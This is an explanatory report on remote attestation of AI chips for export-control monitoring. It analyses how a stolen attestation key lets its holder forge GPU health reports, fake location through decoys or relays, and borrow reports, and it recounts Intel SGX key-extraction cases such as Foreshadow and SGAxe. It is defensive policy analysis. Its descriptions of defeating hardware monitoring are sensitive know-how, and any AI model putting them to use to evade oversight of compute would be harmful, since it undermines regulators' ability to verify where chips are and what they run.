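# Forged chip health reports after the theft of an attestation key

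## What a signed chip health report proves

Attestation lets a computer chip give evidence about itself to someone at a distance. The chip measures the software it runs, puts the result and its identity in a short message, and signs the message with a secret key that is meant never to leave the hardware. The recipient checks the signature and decides whether to believe the message. Cloud customers use attestation to check that a rented machine is genuine and runs the right software before they send it private data.

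Governments are now considering another use for it. The United States restricts exports of the most advanced AI chips, most of which are GPUs (graphics processing units, the processors that train and run large AI models), but it has had trouble enforcing the rule. In March 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, the Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to smuggle AI chips worth billions of dollars to China. One remedy would have every governed chip send a health report at regular times. A health report is a signed message that gives the chip's identity, its measured software state and operating data such as temperature, error counts and use. The verifier receives the reports and decides whether to believe them. The check-in interval is the scheduled time between two consecutive reports from one chip.

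What a signed health report proves depends on the attestation key, the secret key inside the chip that signs the report. Following one report while the key is still safe helps show what a verifier loses when someone copies the key.

### One report, from chip to verifier

Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, traced the process on the H100, a data-centre GPU of NVIDIA's Hopper generation. Confidential computing means that the hardware shields a customer's data from the owner of the machine that processes it. NVIDIA publishes few specifications for this mode, so the team instrumented the open-source part of the driver, read patents and presentations, and labelled its guesses. Some details remain unclear, including which of the GPU's security processors signs the reports. NVIDIA's patents name one and an NVIDIA presentation names another, though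 the team thinks this makes no difference to a user.

When the GPU starts, each piece of firmware (the low-level software that runs the chip's own controllers) must carry a valid NVIDIA signature to run. This blocks foreign firmware but allows an old NVIDIA version with a known flaw, because that version's signature is also genuine. So the chip also measures what it has loaded and records the results. Each record contains a cryptographic hash, a short string that the chip computes from a component and that changes if anyone alters the component. An H100 report has 64 of these records, along with a block of data from which the verifier can read the driver and firmware versions.

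Before the chip produces a report, the verifier sends it a nonce, a random number used only once, which the chip includes in the message it signs. Without the nonce, anyone who had recorded a good report could send it again later. Only the party that chose the nonce can be sure the report was signed afterward. The command-line tool described in NVIDIA's *Introduction* takes the nonce as an option and uses a local verifier by default, which suits a customer who wants to check a rented GPU. An outside monitor has to choose its own nonce and check the report somewhere the chip's owner cannot reach.

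The report's signature uses a pair of keys, a private key sk that the signer keeps secret and a public key pk that anyone may have. The signer computes s = Sign(sk, m) for a message m, and anyone can then compute Verify(pk, m, s), which returns true or false. The mathematics supports the claim that nobody without sk can produce, in any practical amount of time, an s that passes for a message the key's holder never signed. A passing check therefore proves that someone who held the key signed exactly this message. It does not prove that the message is true or that the signer was a chip. To conclude that the chip signed it, we must also assume that only the chip has the key, and checking the signature cannot test that assumption.

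The verifier also needs evidence that the public key belongs to a genuine GPU, which certificates provide. A certificate is a signed message in which the holder of one key states that another public key belongs to a certain party. During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a unique device identity key into each chip, and an NVIDIA provisioning authority signs a certificate for it. At start-up, the chip derives its attestation key pair from measurements of its own state and uses the device identity key to sign a certificate for the new public key. Gu and colleagues count five certificates in the chain: attestation, device identity, provisioner, model and root. The GPU supplies the first two, and the driver supplies the rest. Because an attacker may control the driver, the verifier replaces the root certificate it receives with its own copy.

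Next the verifier checks with an NVIDIA service whether any certificate in the chain has been revoked. *GPU Claims*, NVIDIA's list of what a verifier can establish from a GPU attestation, gives the possible answers as good, revoked and unknown. Each answer has its own signature and nonce, so nobody can replay an old "good". But the service can only return what NVIDIA already knows, so the answer is still "good" if a thief has copied a key and nobody has noticed.

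Finally, the verifier downloads NVIDIA's signed reference values for that driver and firmware version and compares them with the measurements in the report. It accepts the report if the signature verifies, the nonce is the one it sent, the certificate chain ends in its own copy of the root, no certificate has been revoked and the measurements match. Intel's documentation on attesting a CPU and a GPU together distinguishes the verifier from the relying party, which decides how to act on the verifier's result. In confidential computing, the relying party is a customer, who may then switch the GPU into its ready state. Under a governance scheme, it might be an export-control office, which might issue an audit finding.

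Intel's own system, SGX, follows the same pattern. SGX protects a program inside a walled-off part of the processor called an enclave, and Intel calls the signed attestation a quote. Sharemind's *Intel SGX® Remote Attestation*, the documentation of a product that builds on SGX, explains why a recipient should trust each key. Intel alone holds the root key and the key below it. The key that certifies an individual processor derives from a secret that both Intel and the processor hold. The attestation key belongs to the Quoting Enclave, which generates it and shares it with nobody. At every link, the recipient has to trust that the holder stores the key safely and uses it only as documented. In the newer variant, ECDSA, the recipient checks the quote with certificates downloaded from Intel. In the older one, EPID, the recipient had to send the quote to Intel for checking and did not learn which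 machine had signed it.

A quote can also include additional data from the enclave, so a designer could put temperature readings there, covered by the signature. The signature would then prove that the enclave's code had supplied those readings, but not that the chip was that hot.

The premise that only the chip has the key depends on who might try to extract it. The H100's designers had a dishonest cloud operator in mind, whom Gu and colleagues describe as someone who administers the host computer, may replace the GPU's firmware and may tap the connection between CPU and GPU. The threat model excludes anyone who opens the chip package and probes the inside, on the ground that such attacks are highly impractical. That exclusion is reasonable for cloud customers, but less so for a regulator whose suspect owns the chip and can keep it in a laboratory for years.

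### What the chip signs and what the owner's software sends

The health report defined above puts operating data under the same signature as identity and software state, but NVIDIA's current products do not. *GPU Claims* lists fields for the hardware model, a device identifier, the software versions, the security settings and the outcome of each check, and none for temperature, power, error counts or usage.

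NVIDIA Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring service that became generally available in May 2026, relies on an agent, a small program that the customer installs on the GPU server. Power, temperature and error data stream to the service in near real time. Separately, either daily or on demand, the agent obtains integrity measurements from the GPU, signed with the help of certificates on the device, and sends them to NVIDIA's remote attestation service, which returns a pass or a fail. In its description of Fleet Intelligence, NVIDIA mentions a signature only for these integrity measurements.

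| Content | Where it comes from | Signature by the chip | Timing in Fleet Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware model, device identifier | GPU and its certificates | Yes | Daily or on demand |
| Firmware and driver measurements, secure-boot and debug status | GPU | Yes | Daily or on demand |
| Power, temperature, clock speeds, utilisation, memory, error events | Agent on the owner's server | None described | Near real time |

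The signed rows apply only to some chips. Fleet Intelligence supports attestation on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, on systems outside confidential-computing mode according to *RPM Installation*, NVIDIA's setup guide for the agent. The agent also runs on Hopper GPUs, but without attestation. So an H100, which is a Hopper GPU, can attest to a cloud customer in the way Gu and colleagues describe, but it sends Fleet Intelligence no signed data.

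The unsigned stream comes from an agent running on a machine that the owner administers. According to NVIDIA's *Architecture*, the agent finds the components, collects the readings, evaluates their health and then publishes the result. The owner installs the agent with full administrator rights. In the example in NVIDIA's configuration guide, a file on the owner's server sets the collection interval (two minutes) and the components to monitor. The agent's source code is public, so an owner can see what data it sends out, but this does not assure a distant verifier of which code the owner is running. Encrypting the connection would protect the readings in transit but would not solve that problem.

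Chip health reports were originally designed for operators who want to catch failing GPUs early, and these operators have no motive to falsify the data on their own dashboards. Falsification becomes a concern when a third party uses the same data as evidence against the operator.

The signed part is limited as evidence because it hardly varies. While a GPU's firmware and driver stay the same, the values that a verifier compares are the same every day, and they match the reference values for every other GPU of that model with that software. Only the nonce changes. The readings that vary with the chip's work, and might distinguish a real machine from an invented one, are in the stream that the chip does not sign.

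### Monitoring in use and monitoring on paper

NVIDIA announced Fleet Intelligence in December 2025 as an opt-in service for data-centre operators. Customers would install the software themselves, and it would have read-only access to their machines. NVIDIA also stated that its GPUs contain no hardware tracking technology or kill switches. Less than a year later, the service had become a tool for enforcing export controls. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 NVIDIA said it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out GPUs) outside the United States to use the service. NVIDIA also said it would continue to visit customer sites after delivery to check that the chips were still there.

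The checks are meant to support audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US office that administers export controls, but NVIDIA has disclosed no enforcement procedure or penalty for failing to comply, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that the company has not said when the requirement takes effect or exactly how location will be checked. NVIDIA says the service currently covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. Since the service accepts Hopper chips without attestation, the number of chips that send it signed evidence may be much smaller.

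Public accounts agree that NVIDIA's software estimates a chip's location from communication delay. PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs*, relaying Reuters, says the software uses the delay between the GPU and NVIDIA's servers and is about as accurate as looking up an internet address. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) also mentions delay, together with data from the server. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives t seconds after the question comes from a distance of at most ct/2, where c is the speed of light. One millisecond allows about 150 kilometres, or about 100 if the signal runs through optical fibre. Delays in network equipment lengthen t and loosen the bound. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites the think tank CSET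 for an accuracy of about 20 miles at best, which corresponds to roughly a third of a millisecond in fibre and is good enough to tell Singapore from Shenzhen. But the bound applies to whatever device answered, and identifying that device as a particular GPU again depends on a key that only the GPU should have.

The daily integrity check is the closest thing in NVIDIA's current service to a periodic check-in. A stricter scheme, still only a proposal for these chips, would let a chip keep running only if it reported on schedule. That would require a way to switch chips off, which NVIDIA says its GPUs don't have.

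The Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025 to stop the diversion of AI chips to countries such as China, may change the incentives. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). News accounts differ on what the bill would require. Asianet Newsable, following a release from the House select committee on China, says it would require location verification. ZDNet Korea describes it as light regulation that accepts existing security practices and forces neither location tracking nor remote shut-off.

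The committee's text supports the looser reading. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, disclaims any legal expertise but quotes the definition of a chip security mechanism as a "software-, firmware-, or hardware-enabled security mechanism or a physical security mechanism". Periodic audits at the customer's site count as one. The Commerce Department would choose among the options and would have up to a year after enactment to impose a requirement on exported chips. *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) lists the main options as facility inspections, company attestations and location checks by ping, in which the sender times the reply to a short message. "Attestation" there appears to mean a declaration by the company, with no chip or key involved. The department could thus satisfy the Act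 without requiring any GPU to sign anything. However, the text calls for techniques that are feasible on the date of enactment, which favours tools already in service, most obviously Fleet Intelligence.

Whether the tracking is feasible has been disputed. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the bill's mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, told MIT Technology Review in November that NVIDIA's representatives had privately assured him the company could implement them, though they never put it in writing. NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment, so Foster is the only source for the claim. Two weeks later, NVIDIA announced that it would use Fleet Intelligence to verify location, which makes the claim easier to believe.

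By early December 2026 the bill was close to passage. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reported from unnamed sources that the last lawmaker whose consent was needed had agreed to attach it, with minimal changes, to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. The final text was not yet public, and neither chamber had held its last vote. If the Act becomes law around the new year with its deadline intact, Commerce will have until about the end of 2027 to choose a mechanism.

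A regulator who relies on signed reports depends on the secrecy of keys inside chips in other people's buildings. If one of those keys leaks, whoever holds it can sign any nonce the verifier sends and fill in the measurements from NVIDIA's reference values. The revocation service will keep returning "good" until somebody reports the theft, so the forged reports will pass every cryptographic check. To detect the forgery, the verifier would need other evidence in the reports.

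## Working out what a stolen key lets its holder claim

After an attestation key is stolen, the verifier first needs to know how many chips the thief can impersonate. That depends on whether the manufacturer designed signatures to reveal which chip produced them. Intel has built SGX attestation both ways, so the two designs can be compared directly.

### One key for one chip or for millions

Intel's older system, EPID (Enhanced Privacy ID), uses group signatures, in which many signers hold different private keys and one public key verifies all their signatures.

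*CacheQuote*, by Dall, De Micheli and colleagues, describes the steps. The issuer, Intel, generates a group public key gpk and a secret for admitting members. Each processor runs a joining protocol with Intel and obtains its own private key skᵢ, which Intel never learns. The processor signs a message m with skᵢ, and the verifier checks the signature against gpk. A valid signature proves that some member of the group signed m. In the fully anonymous mode, signatures are also unlinkable, meaning that nobody can tell whether two came from the same processor, even if Intel and the verifier pool everything they know.

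Intel made EPID signatures unlinkable because its own server checked the quotes, and signatures that identified the machine would have told Intel which machines were using which services. But unlinkability also protects a thief. *SGAxe*, in which van Schaik, Kwong and Genkin extracted EPID keys from an Intel machine, reports that a group contains millions of processors and that anyone with one member's private key can forge signatures for the whole group. Its example is Town Crier, a service that uses SGX to feed data from websites to programs on a blockchain. A cautious user might query many Town Crier machines and take the majority answer, but an attacker with one stolen key could answer as every one of those machines and control the vote.

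EPID also has a pseudonymous, or linkable, mode, in which a verifier can recognise that signatures come from the same chip. The two modes differ in one step of the signing algorithm. Part of each processor's private key is a random number f. To sign, the processor takes a number B, computes K = Bᶠ and includes both B and K in the signature. The calculation uses a mathematical group in which nobody can practically work out f from B and K. In the unlinkable mode, the processor picks a new random B for each signature, so K changes too. In the linkable mode, it uses the same B for every signature it sends to a given recipient, so K stays the same and serves as a pseudonym.

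A thief with one key therefore has one pseudonym per recipient, however many reports he signs. Van Schaik and colleagues call it lucky that Intel does not recommend the unlinkable mode by default, because recipients can then recognise forged quotes as coming from a different platform. A recipient can do this only if it has recorded the K of the machine it normally deals with, since a forgery made with another machine's key will have a different K. A recipient dealing with the machine for the first time has no earlier K to compare. Two recipients that use different values of B cannot match their pseudonyms, so the thief could use the same key with both unnoticed.

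Intel's newer system, DCAP (Data Center Attestation Primitives), no longer keeps the processor anonymous to the recipient of a quote. According to *SoK* (2025), a survey of protected virtual machines in public clouds, each processor has a Provisioning Certification Key, or PCK, and Intel signs a certificate for it. During setup, the quoting enclave generates an attestation key, and another Intel enclave signs the public half with the PCK. Every quote includes both certificates. Intel's TDX, which protects a whole virtual machine rather than a single program as SGX does, follows the same pattern. A key stolen under DCAP therefore lets its holder impersonate one processor, and every forgery contains that processor's certificate.

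A verifier can keep a list of the processors it expects and refuse all others. In its response to two physical attacks on SGX, Intel notes that owners can show which platforms they control by identifying the certificates they hold. *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, describes extracting keys from Intel server processors and suggests accepting only processors known to be in physically secure places. Such a list blocks a key stolen from an unlisted machine but not one taken from a listed machine, which is the more likely case when the suspect is a monitored owner.

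The verifier should also count machines by their PCK certificates rather than their attestation keys. TEE.fail demonstrates an attack that extracts the PCK itself and uses it to certify attestation keys generated by the attacker. A thief could create any number of these keys, and a verifier that counted them would mistake each one for a separate machine, even though they would all have the same PCK certificate.

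Gu and colleagues describe NVIDIA's certificate chain as also specific to each chip, and again the damage depends on which key the thief has. If the measurements from which the chip derives its attestation key cover the firmware, a firmware update would give the chip a new key. A thief with only the old key would then have only the old certificate, and a verifier that required the new firmware would probably reject his reports. Theft of the device identity key does more damage, because its holder can certify a new attestation key whenever one is needed.

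### Which statements the thief can choose

The certificates fix some of what a forged report can claim, and the thief chooses the rest. Software state is the easiest part to falsify because the thief can copy NVIDIA's reference values. The signing step doesn't restrict what the report claims. In the SGAxe study, Intel's server approved a quote whose software measurement was a joke sentence.

Operating data takes more work to forge. In Fleet Intelligence, an owner can already falsify temperature or utilisation without any key, since the chip does not sign those readings. If a future chip did sign them, a thief with its key could sign any numbers, but would have to invent them, because no vendor publishes the correct temperature of a particular chip at a given time. The invented readings would also have to be consistent with each other and with what the verifier already knows about that chip.

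The hardware model that a forger can claim depends on the kind of key. Using an EPID key, the SGAxe researchers got a laptop-class machine that had failed Intel's attestation to pass as the newer machine they had taken the key from. With NVIDIA's per-chip certificates, the key determines both the model and the device identifier, because one certificate in the chain covers the model. A key from an H100 can only produce reports that claim to come from that H100. But the certificate describes the chip that NVIDIA made, which may not be the hardware that signs the report. An ordinary server with the key would pass as an H100, and so would a newer, more powerful GPU whose owner wanted to understate what he had.

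### What a timed reply proves about location

Location is the claim that matters most for export controls, and a stolen key undermines it more completely than any other. An ordinary GPU attestation doesn't include the machine's location, as the literature review in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out. Proposals to add location mostly rely on timing. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a version in which a landmark, a trusted server at a known place, sends the chip a challenge, checks that the reply is signed with the chip's unique private key, and converts the delay into a distance. With several landmarks, the verifier can narrow the chip's location to a region.

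Location verification relies on the speed of light to judge how far away a chip is, and on the chip's secret key to identify it. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early study by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, explicitly assumes that the chip can keep this key from adversaries.

Suppose a landmark in Singapore sends a fresh nonce and receives a correctly signed reply one millisecond later. The signer held the key and, if the signal went by fibre, was within about 100 kilometres of the landmark. The reply shows that the chip was there too only if no one has copied its key. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) describes how an adversary could move the chip and leave a decoy to answer the challenges. The decoy needs no GPU, because signing a short message takes very little computation. The real chip could be running in Shenzhen,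 some 2,600 kilometres away.

Adding landmarks doesn't help, because they all measure their distance to the decoy. Their results therefore agree with each other and with the registered address.

Compare an adversary who has moved the chip but failed to extract its key. He has to forward each challenge to Shenzhen and carry the chip's reply back, which takes at least 26 milliseconds in fibre. The landmark can notice that, provided honest replies don't vary by as much. Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues (2026), in *5G CATS*, express the adversary's room for manoeuvre as

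d = c_f (T − T_min) / 2

where c_f is the speed of light in fibre, T is the longest delay the verifier accepts, T_min is the fastest honest reply and d is the length of relay that the adversary can hide. Their design puts a 5G radio inside the GPU package, which takes the owner's computer out of the path. In simulation this cut T − T_min to 2.60 milliseconds, so that d is 260 kilometres. The simulated verifier rejected every reply relayed over 300 kilometres. They have not built the hardware, and the simulation had one device per cell and no competing traffic.

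Better timing helps only against relays, because a decoy with a copied key can be placed next to the landmark, where it adds no delay. The decoy is also cheaper to run than a relay. IAPS estimates that an adversary who wants a chip in Russia to appear to be in Poland would pay between $7,800 and $117,000 a month for a private fibre line from Kaliningrad to Gdańsk. A copied key needs no such line and works at any distance.

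Rajaraman and colleagues assume that nobody can open the GPU package, so their design does not claim to protect against key theft. The verifier does also compare the cell that the chip reports with the mobile carrier's record of where the chip is connected. But a mobile network also recognises its subscribers by secret keys. Someone who extracted those as well could connect a decoy radio to the approved cell, and the carrier's record would then match the false report.

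*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) rates delay-based checks as highly effective. It lists three ways to evade them: slowing the replies, speeding them up over private lines, and taking control of landmark servers. It proposes a registry of chips and a denser network of landmarks near risky jurisdictions, but neither would expose a decoy with the right key at the right address. The rating seems fair for the smugglers we would expect today, few of whom could probably extract a key from an AI chip, but it should not be applied to an adversary who can.

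Tee and Happel propose identifying a GPU by its physical quirks instead of a key. Their program makes the GPU's processing units race to update a shared counter. The order in which they arrive varies slightly between chips because of manufacturing differences, so it serves as a fingerprint. Each challenge includes a fresh seed that changes the race, so a recorded answer is useless later. The manufacturer or regulator would record each chip's answers to many seeds before sale. On 24 rented H200 GPUs, with two seeds and ten runs for each, a single run identified the right chip 98.8 per cent of the time, and the better of two runs always did.

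This is promising as a way to identify a chip, but it is far from adequate as a location check. One run takes about 2.9 seconds. If that time varied by 1 per cent, or if the adversary could speed the program up by as much, the 29 milliseconds gained would hide a fibre relay of about 2,900 kilometres, more than the distance from Singapore to Shenzhen. The authors warn about uneven and shortened running times. They also say that the scheme fails if somebody can simulate a chip well enough to answer without it. Only repeated attempts to break the scheme could show whether such a simulation is possible.

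### Who controls the real chip

So far the thief could have been anyone. For the verifier it makes a great difference whether he also controls the chip.

In outsider theft, someone steals the key of an honest owner, whose chip keeps reporting. The thief might want to pass off his own machine as trustworthy, for instance to receive confidential data from customers who check attestations. If each chip has its own key, his reports and the honest chip's reports reach the verifier under the same identity. The two sets of reports may contradict each other even if each is plausible alone. For example, two check-ins may arrive where the schedule allows one, the firmware versions may differ on the same day, or replies may come from two cities at once. The thief could try to block the honest chip's reports, but then that chip would drop out of the scheme and its owner would have good reason to complain.

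In owner forgery, the chip's owner extracts the key and controls both the chip and the forged reports. Unlike an outsider, he usually wants the real chip to escape monitoring while its record stays clean. He can stop the chip from contacting the verifier and send forged reports in its place, on schedule and from the registered address. The verifier then receives no genuine reports that conflict with the forged ones, though the owner may still make mistakes in the data he invents, and an inspector may still find an empty slot in the rack.

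A stolen attestation key would let its holder fake the presence of missing servers in remote checks. Avellar and Grunewald describe an alleged physical version of this, for which three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro were indicted in 2026. According to the indictment, the scheme used non-working replica servers with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers to stand in for machines already shipped to China.

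Which of the two cases applies depends on who controls the chip at the time of the forgery, not on who legally owns it. A reseller who copied a key before selling the GPU would become an outsider on the day the buyer plugged it in, because the buyer's chip would start sending honest reports. An owner who copies the key and destroys the chip, perhaps while extracting the key, is in the strongest position because the chip can no longer send honest reports, but he loses the GPU.

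A forger may also use one key for several machines. If someone extracts a key and installs it in five smuggled or counterfeit GPUs, all five will attest as the same chip. A verifier that receives all five sets of reports will find one chip in five places, doing the work of five. But attestation for cloud customers doesn't collect the reports in one place. Each customer checks the GPU it has rented, by default with a verifier on its own side, and never learns what other customers received, so five customers could accept the same identity at the same time. Per-chip keys make the duplication visible only to someone who collects the reports centrally and compares identities, as a regulator would.

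If the stolen key is an unlinkable group key, even a central collector would not notice that five machines were using it, because their signatures would look like signatures from five members of the group.

### Replayed, relayed and borrowed reports

A false report can come from a replay rather than a stolen key, and an investigator who assumes theft may revoke a sound key and leave the real fault in place. In a forgery, somebody other than the chip signs a message with the chip's key. In a replay, an adversary resends a message that the chip signed earlier, to hide a change since then. A fresh nonce prevents this. Rajaraman and colleagues use a packet number for the same purpose. It advances every round, so an old reply has the wrong number. If replays get through, the fault is in how the verifier issues or checks its nonces.

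In a relay attack, the correct chip signs the verifier's nonce when asked, and the adversary only passes the messages over a greater distance than the verifier assumes. The signature is genuine and fresh, so the elapsed time is the only evidence of the relay.

A borrowed report is a genuine, fresh report from another machine. Chuang and colleagues presented an NVIDIA attestation report from a GPU in a different computer as if it came from their own. They didn't need to extract any NVIDIA key. Their stolen key was Intel's, which was enough because of how the two companies' systems work together.

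NVIDIA's protected mode works only when the GPU is paired with a virtual machine that the CPU protects through TDX or AMD's equivalent, as Gu and colleagues explain. A customer therefore checks two attestations, one from the CPU and one from the GPU. The GPU's report covers its own identity, its firmware and the nonce. The customer infers that this GPU belongs to this virtual machine because the software inside the virtual machine requested the report, and the CPU's attestation verifies that software. Once the team could forge the CPU's attestation, the software was no longer constrained and could pass the customer's nonce to a GPU elsewhere, which returned a correct report about itself. The team attacked two applications built on dstack, a toolkit for running programs inside TDX. One hosts programming notebooks and the other provides an interface to a language model. Both passed NVIDIA's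 attestation while their work ran with no hardware protection.

*Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) proposes a defence in which the machine places the NVIDIA report inside the signed data of the Intel quote, so that a single signature covers both. This should stop an adversary who can borrow a GPU report but cannot forge a quote. It does not stop the holder of a stolen Intel key, who can put any GPU report inside a quote and sign it.

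Borrowing a report from another GPU is more dangerous for the cloud customer than for a regulator. The customer usually accepts any genuine GPU of the right model, but a regulator with a registry expects a particular device identifier, and a borrowed report contains the identifier of the GPU that produced it. To satisfy the regulator, the adversary has to relay a report from the registered chip, wherever it now is, and timing checks can detect the relay. If he has that chip's key, he can forge the report by signing it himself.

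### One stolen key in a fleet of 1,000 chips

Suppose a verifier sends a nonce once a day to each chip in a fleet of 1,000 and accepts one answer to each nonce. Someone steals one key. If each chip has its own key, the stolen one belongs to chip 417.

The thief can sign unlimited false reports under any scheme, since signing takes very little computation, but the scheme determines how many can be accepted. With an unlinkable group key, a forged answer to any of the day's 1,000 nonces will pass, so up to 1,000 false reports can enter the record each day, or 365,000 a year. With per-chip keys and a registry, a forged report passes only as chip 417, so up to one can enter each day, or 365 a year.

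| | Unlinkable group key | Linkable group key | Per-chip keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the thief can get a useful key | Any processor in the group, even outside the fleet | Any processor in the group, unless the verifier has recorded the fleet's pseudonyms | Chip 417, for reports about chip 417 |
| Most false reports accepted per day | 1,000 | 1, if the verifier has tied each pseudonym to a chip | 1 |
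| What the verifier sees if an outsider adds one check-in to the fleet's 1,000 | 1,001 valid check-ins, with no way to tell which is extra | One pseudonym twice | Chip 417 twice |
| What it sees if the owner forges reports for the whole fleet | 1,000 valid check-ins | One pseudonym 1,000 times | 1 valid check-in and 999 failures |
| What it sees if the owner forges reports for one chip and silences it | 1,000 valid check-ins | 1,000 pseudonyms, once each | 1,000 chips, once each |

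Under a group signature scheme, any member's key produces a valid signature, so a thief could take a key from an old laptop that never belonged to the fleet and use it to forge reports about 1,000 closely guarded chips without touching any of them. The verifier might require a serial number in each report to tell the chips apart, but a group signature doesn't prove which chip signed, so the forger can enter whichever serial the verifier expects.

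Linkable signatures limit the damage to one chip only if the verifier has recorded which pseudonym belongs to which chip. It has to do this while it can still trust the answers, ideally when the chips are installed. Without that record, it can detect that the same key signed two answers but can't tell which chip to inspect. Per-chip certificates provide this record from the factory.

The last row of the table is the same under all three schemes. An owner who extracts the key of chip 417, stops the chip from reporting and forges only its reports produces exactly the check-ins that the verifier expects. To hide the whole fleet, he would have to extract 1,000 keys if each chip had its own, but only one if the chips shared an unlinkable group key.

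## Reading the record of forged Intel attestation quotes

The fleet of 1,000 chips is hypothetical, but university researchers have extracted attestation keys from Intel processors several times since 2018 and used them to sign false quotes. These cases are the nearest thing to a track record for anyone who plans to rely on signed reports from AI chips, although the keys came from CPUs rather than GPUs.

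Forging a quote requires the attestation key or another key that the signing process trusts, so reading data out of an enclave isn't enough by itself. A forged quote does no harm until somebody accepts it. Press accounts tend to describe all of these attacks as breaks of SGX, which hides differences that matter to a verifier. Two of the best-known breaks involve no forged quote.

### Foreshadow and Plundervolt

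The first forged quotes in this record are in *Foreshadow* (Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues, 2018). The attack exploited the way Intel processors run some instructions before checking whether the program has permission, and it needed no flaw in the enclave's own code. The researchers used it to extract keys from enclaves that Intel had written, then confirmed the keys were right by starting rogue enclaves and forging local and remote attestation responses.

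In local attestation, one enclave proves its identity to another on the same processor. The processor writes a short report about the first enclave and adds an authentication code, which it computes with a secret key that only the second enclave can request. In remote attestation, an enclave sends such a report to the Quoting Enclave, which checks the authentication code and then signs a quote with the attestation key.

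A forger therefore has two ways to produce a false quote. If he has the attestation key, he can sign one on any computer. If he can only forge local reports, he can pass one to the real Quoting Enclave, which will find the authentication code correct and sign the report. The signature then comes from the genuine chip, and no copy of the attestation key exists elsewhere. An investigator who finds a false quote should keep both explanations open. Replacing only the attestation key would not stop a forger of local reports, because the Quoting Enclave would sign his next forged report with the new key.

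The Quoting Enclave stores the attestation key on disk in encrypted form. In *Breaking Virtual Memory Protection and the SGX Ecosystem with Foreshadow*, Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues (2019) explain how their attack revealed the encryption key, which gave them the attestation key. They could then build simulators, which are ordinary programs that pass as enclaves on genuine Intel processors. Any number of simulators could share one leaked attestation key until Intel revoked it.

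The basic attack did not need administrator rights. Van Bulck and colleagues warn that SGX could not protect an enclave even from another customer renting space on the same cloud machine, which makes theft realistic for an outsider who neither owns nor touches the computer. But their more reliable versions assumed full control of the operating system, which the computer's owner has and another customer normally does not.

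The researchers used the forged responses to validate the stolen keys, and the 2018 abstract mentions no outside service that accepted one. The forgery became known because they reported their work to Intel. Intel then found that the underlying flaw extended well beyond SGX to the memory protections that separate cloud customers.

*SGX.Fail*, a 2022 survey of SGX attacks, attributes no stolen attestation key or forged remote quote to Plundervolt (2019), though lists of SGX failures often put it beside Foreshadow, which did produce forged quotes. Plundervolt lowers the processor's supply voltage until calculations inside an enclave go wrong. According to the survey, the attack caused errors in the processor's encryption instructions and recovered encryption keys from the faulty results. It also caused errors in two instructions that attestation depends on, one that writes local reports and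 one that derives keys, but the survey lists encryption keys as what the attack leaked.

On the survey's account, Plundervolt belongs among attacks on the secrets and calculations inside enclaves, not among forged-quote cases. The errors in the report and key-derivation instructions probably explain the grouping, since they sound close to forgery. But a forger has to choose what the report states, and a random error in a local report would most likely leave it with an authentication code that doesn't match, so the Quoting Enclave would reject it. The difference matters to a verifier. After Foreshadow it had to doubt signatures from any machine in the affected group, while after Plundervolt it had to doubt the results of enclaves on machines whose owners could change the voltage.

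### A nursery rhyme with Intel's approval

SGAxe (2020) is the first case in which the recipient is certain, because the researchers sent their forged quote to Intel. Van Schaik and colleagues extracted the EPID keys of a Core i9-9900K desktop processor by reading data that remained in its internal buffers despite Intel's earlier fixes. The machine had Intel's latest microcode, the updatable code inside the processor. Before extracting the keys, the team ran Intel's own attestation example on the machine, and Intel's server rated it as trusted.

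The machine may not have been typical, because the researchers had switched on a processor feature that operating systems disable by default on recent models. However, SGX is supposed to remain secure even when the attacker controls the operating system, and Intel considered the configuration safe. A verifier that required fully updated machines would have accepted this one.

The Quoting Enclave's source code is public, so the team could rebuild the enclave without the step that checks the local report. The modified version would sign anything. They then composed a deliberately absurd quote. They filled the field for the software's measurement with a sentence warning that nobody should trust the enclave, the field that identifies the software's developer with their paper's title, and the field for the enclave's own data with the opening of "Mary Had a Little Lamb". They set a flag that marks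 the enclave as production software rather than a debugging version.

The measurement and developer fields are supposed to contain hashes, which look like random 256-bit numbers. The paper's title has exactly 32 characters, enough to fill such a field. The chance that a given real program would hash to that string is about 1 in 2²⁵⁶, so the values in both fields were impossible in practice. Intel's service still returned the status OK.

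Intel designed the service to work this way. It checks that the signature is valid for the group and that Intel has not revoked the key. The recipient must decide whether the measurement belongs to software it trusts. The joke quote shows how little the signature check covers, but a recipient that compared the measurement with the expected value would have rejected it, though a serious forger would have copied that value.

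Intel also signed its reply and attached its own certificates. The researchers then had a document in which Intel vouched for a quote from an enclave that had never existed, and anyone who trusts Intel could check that document later and believe it. This is a problem for a monitoring scheme that archives the manufacturer's verdicts and discards the raw reports, because its files would contain a false finding with the manufacturer's genuine signature, without the evidence that might have exposed it.

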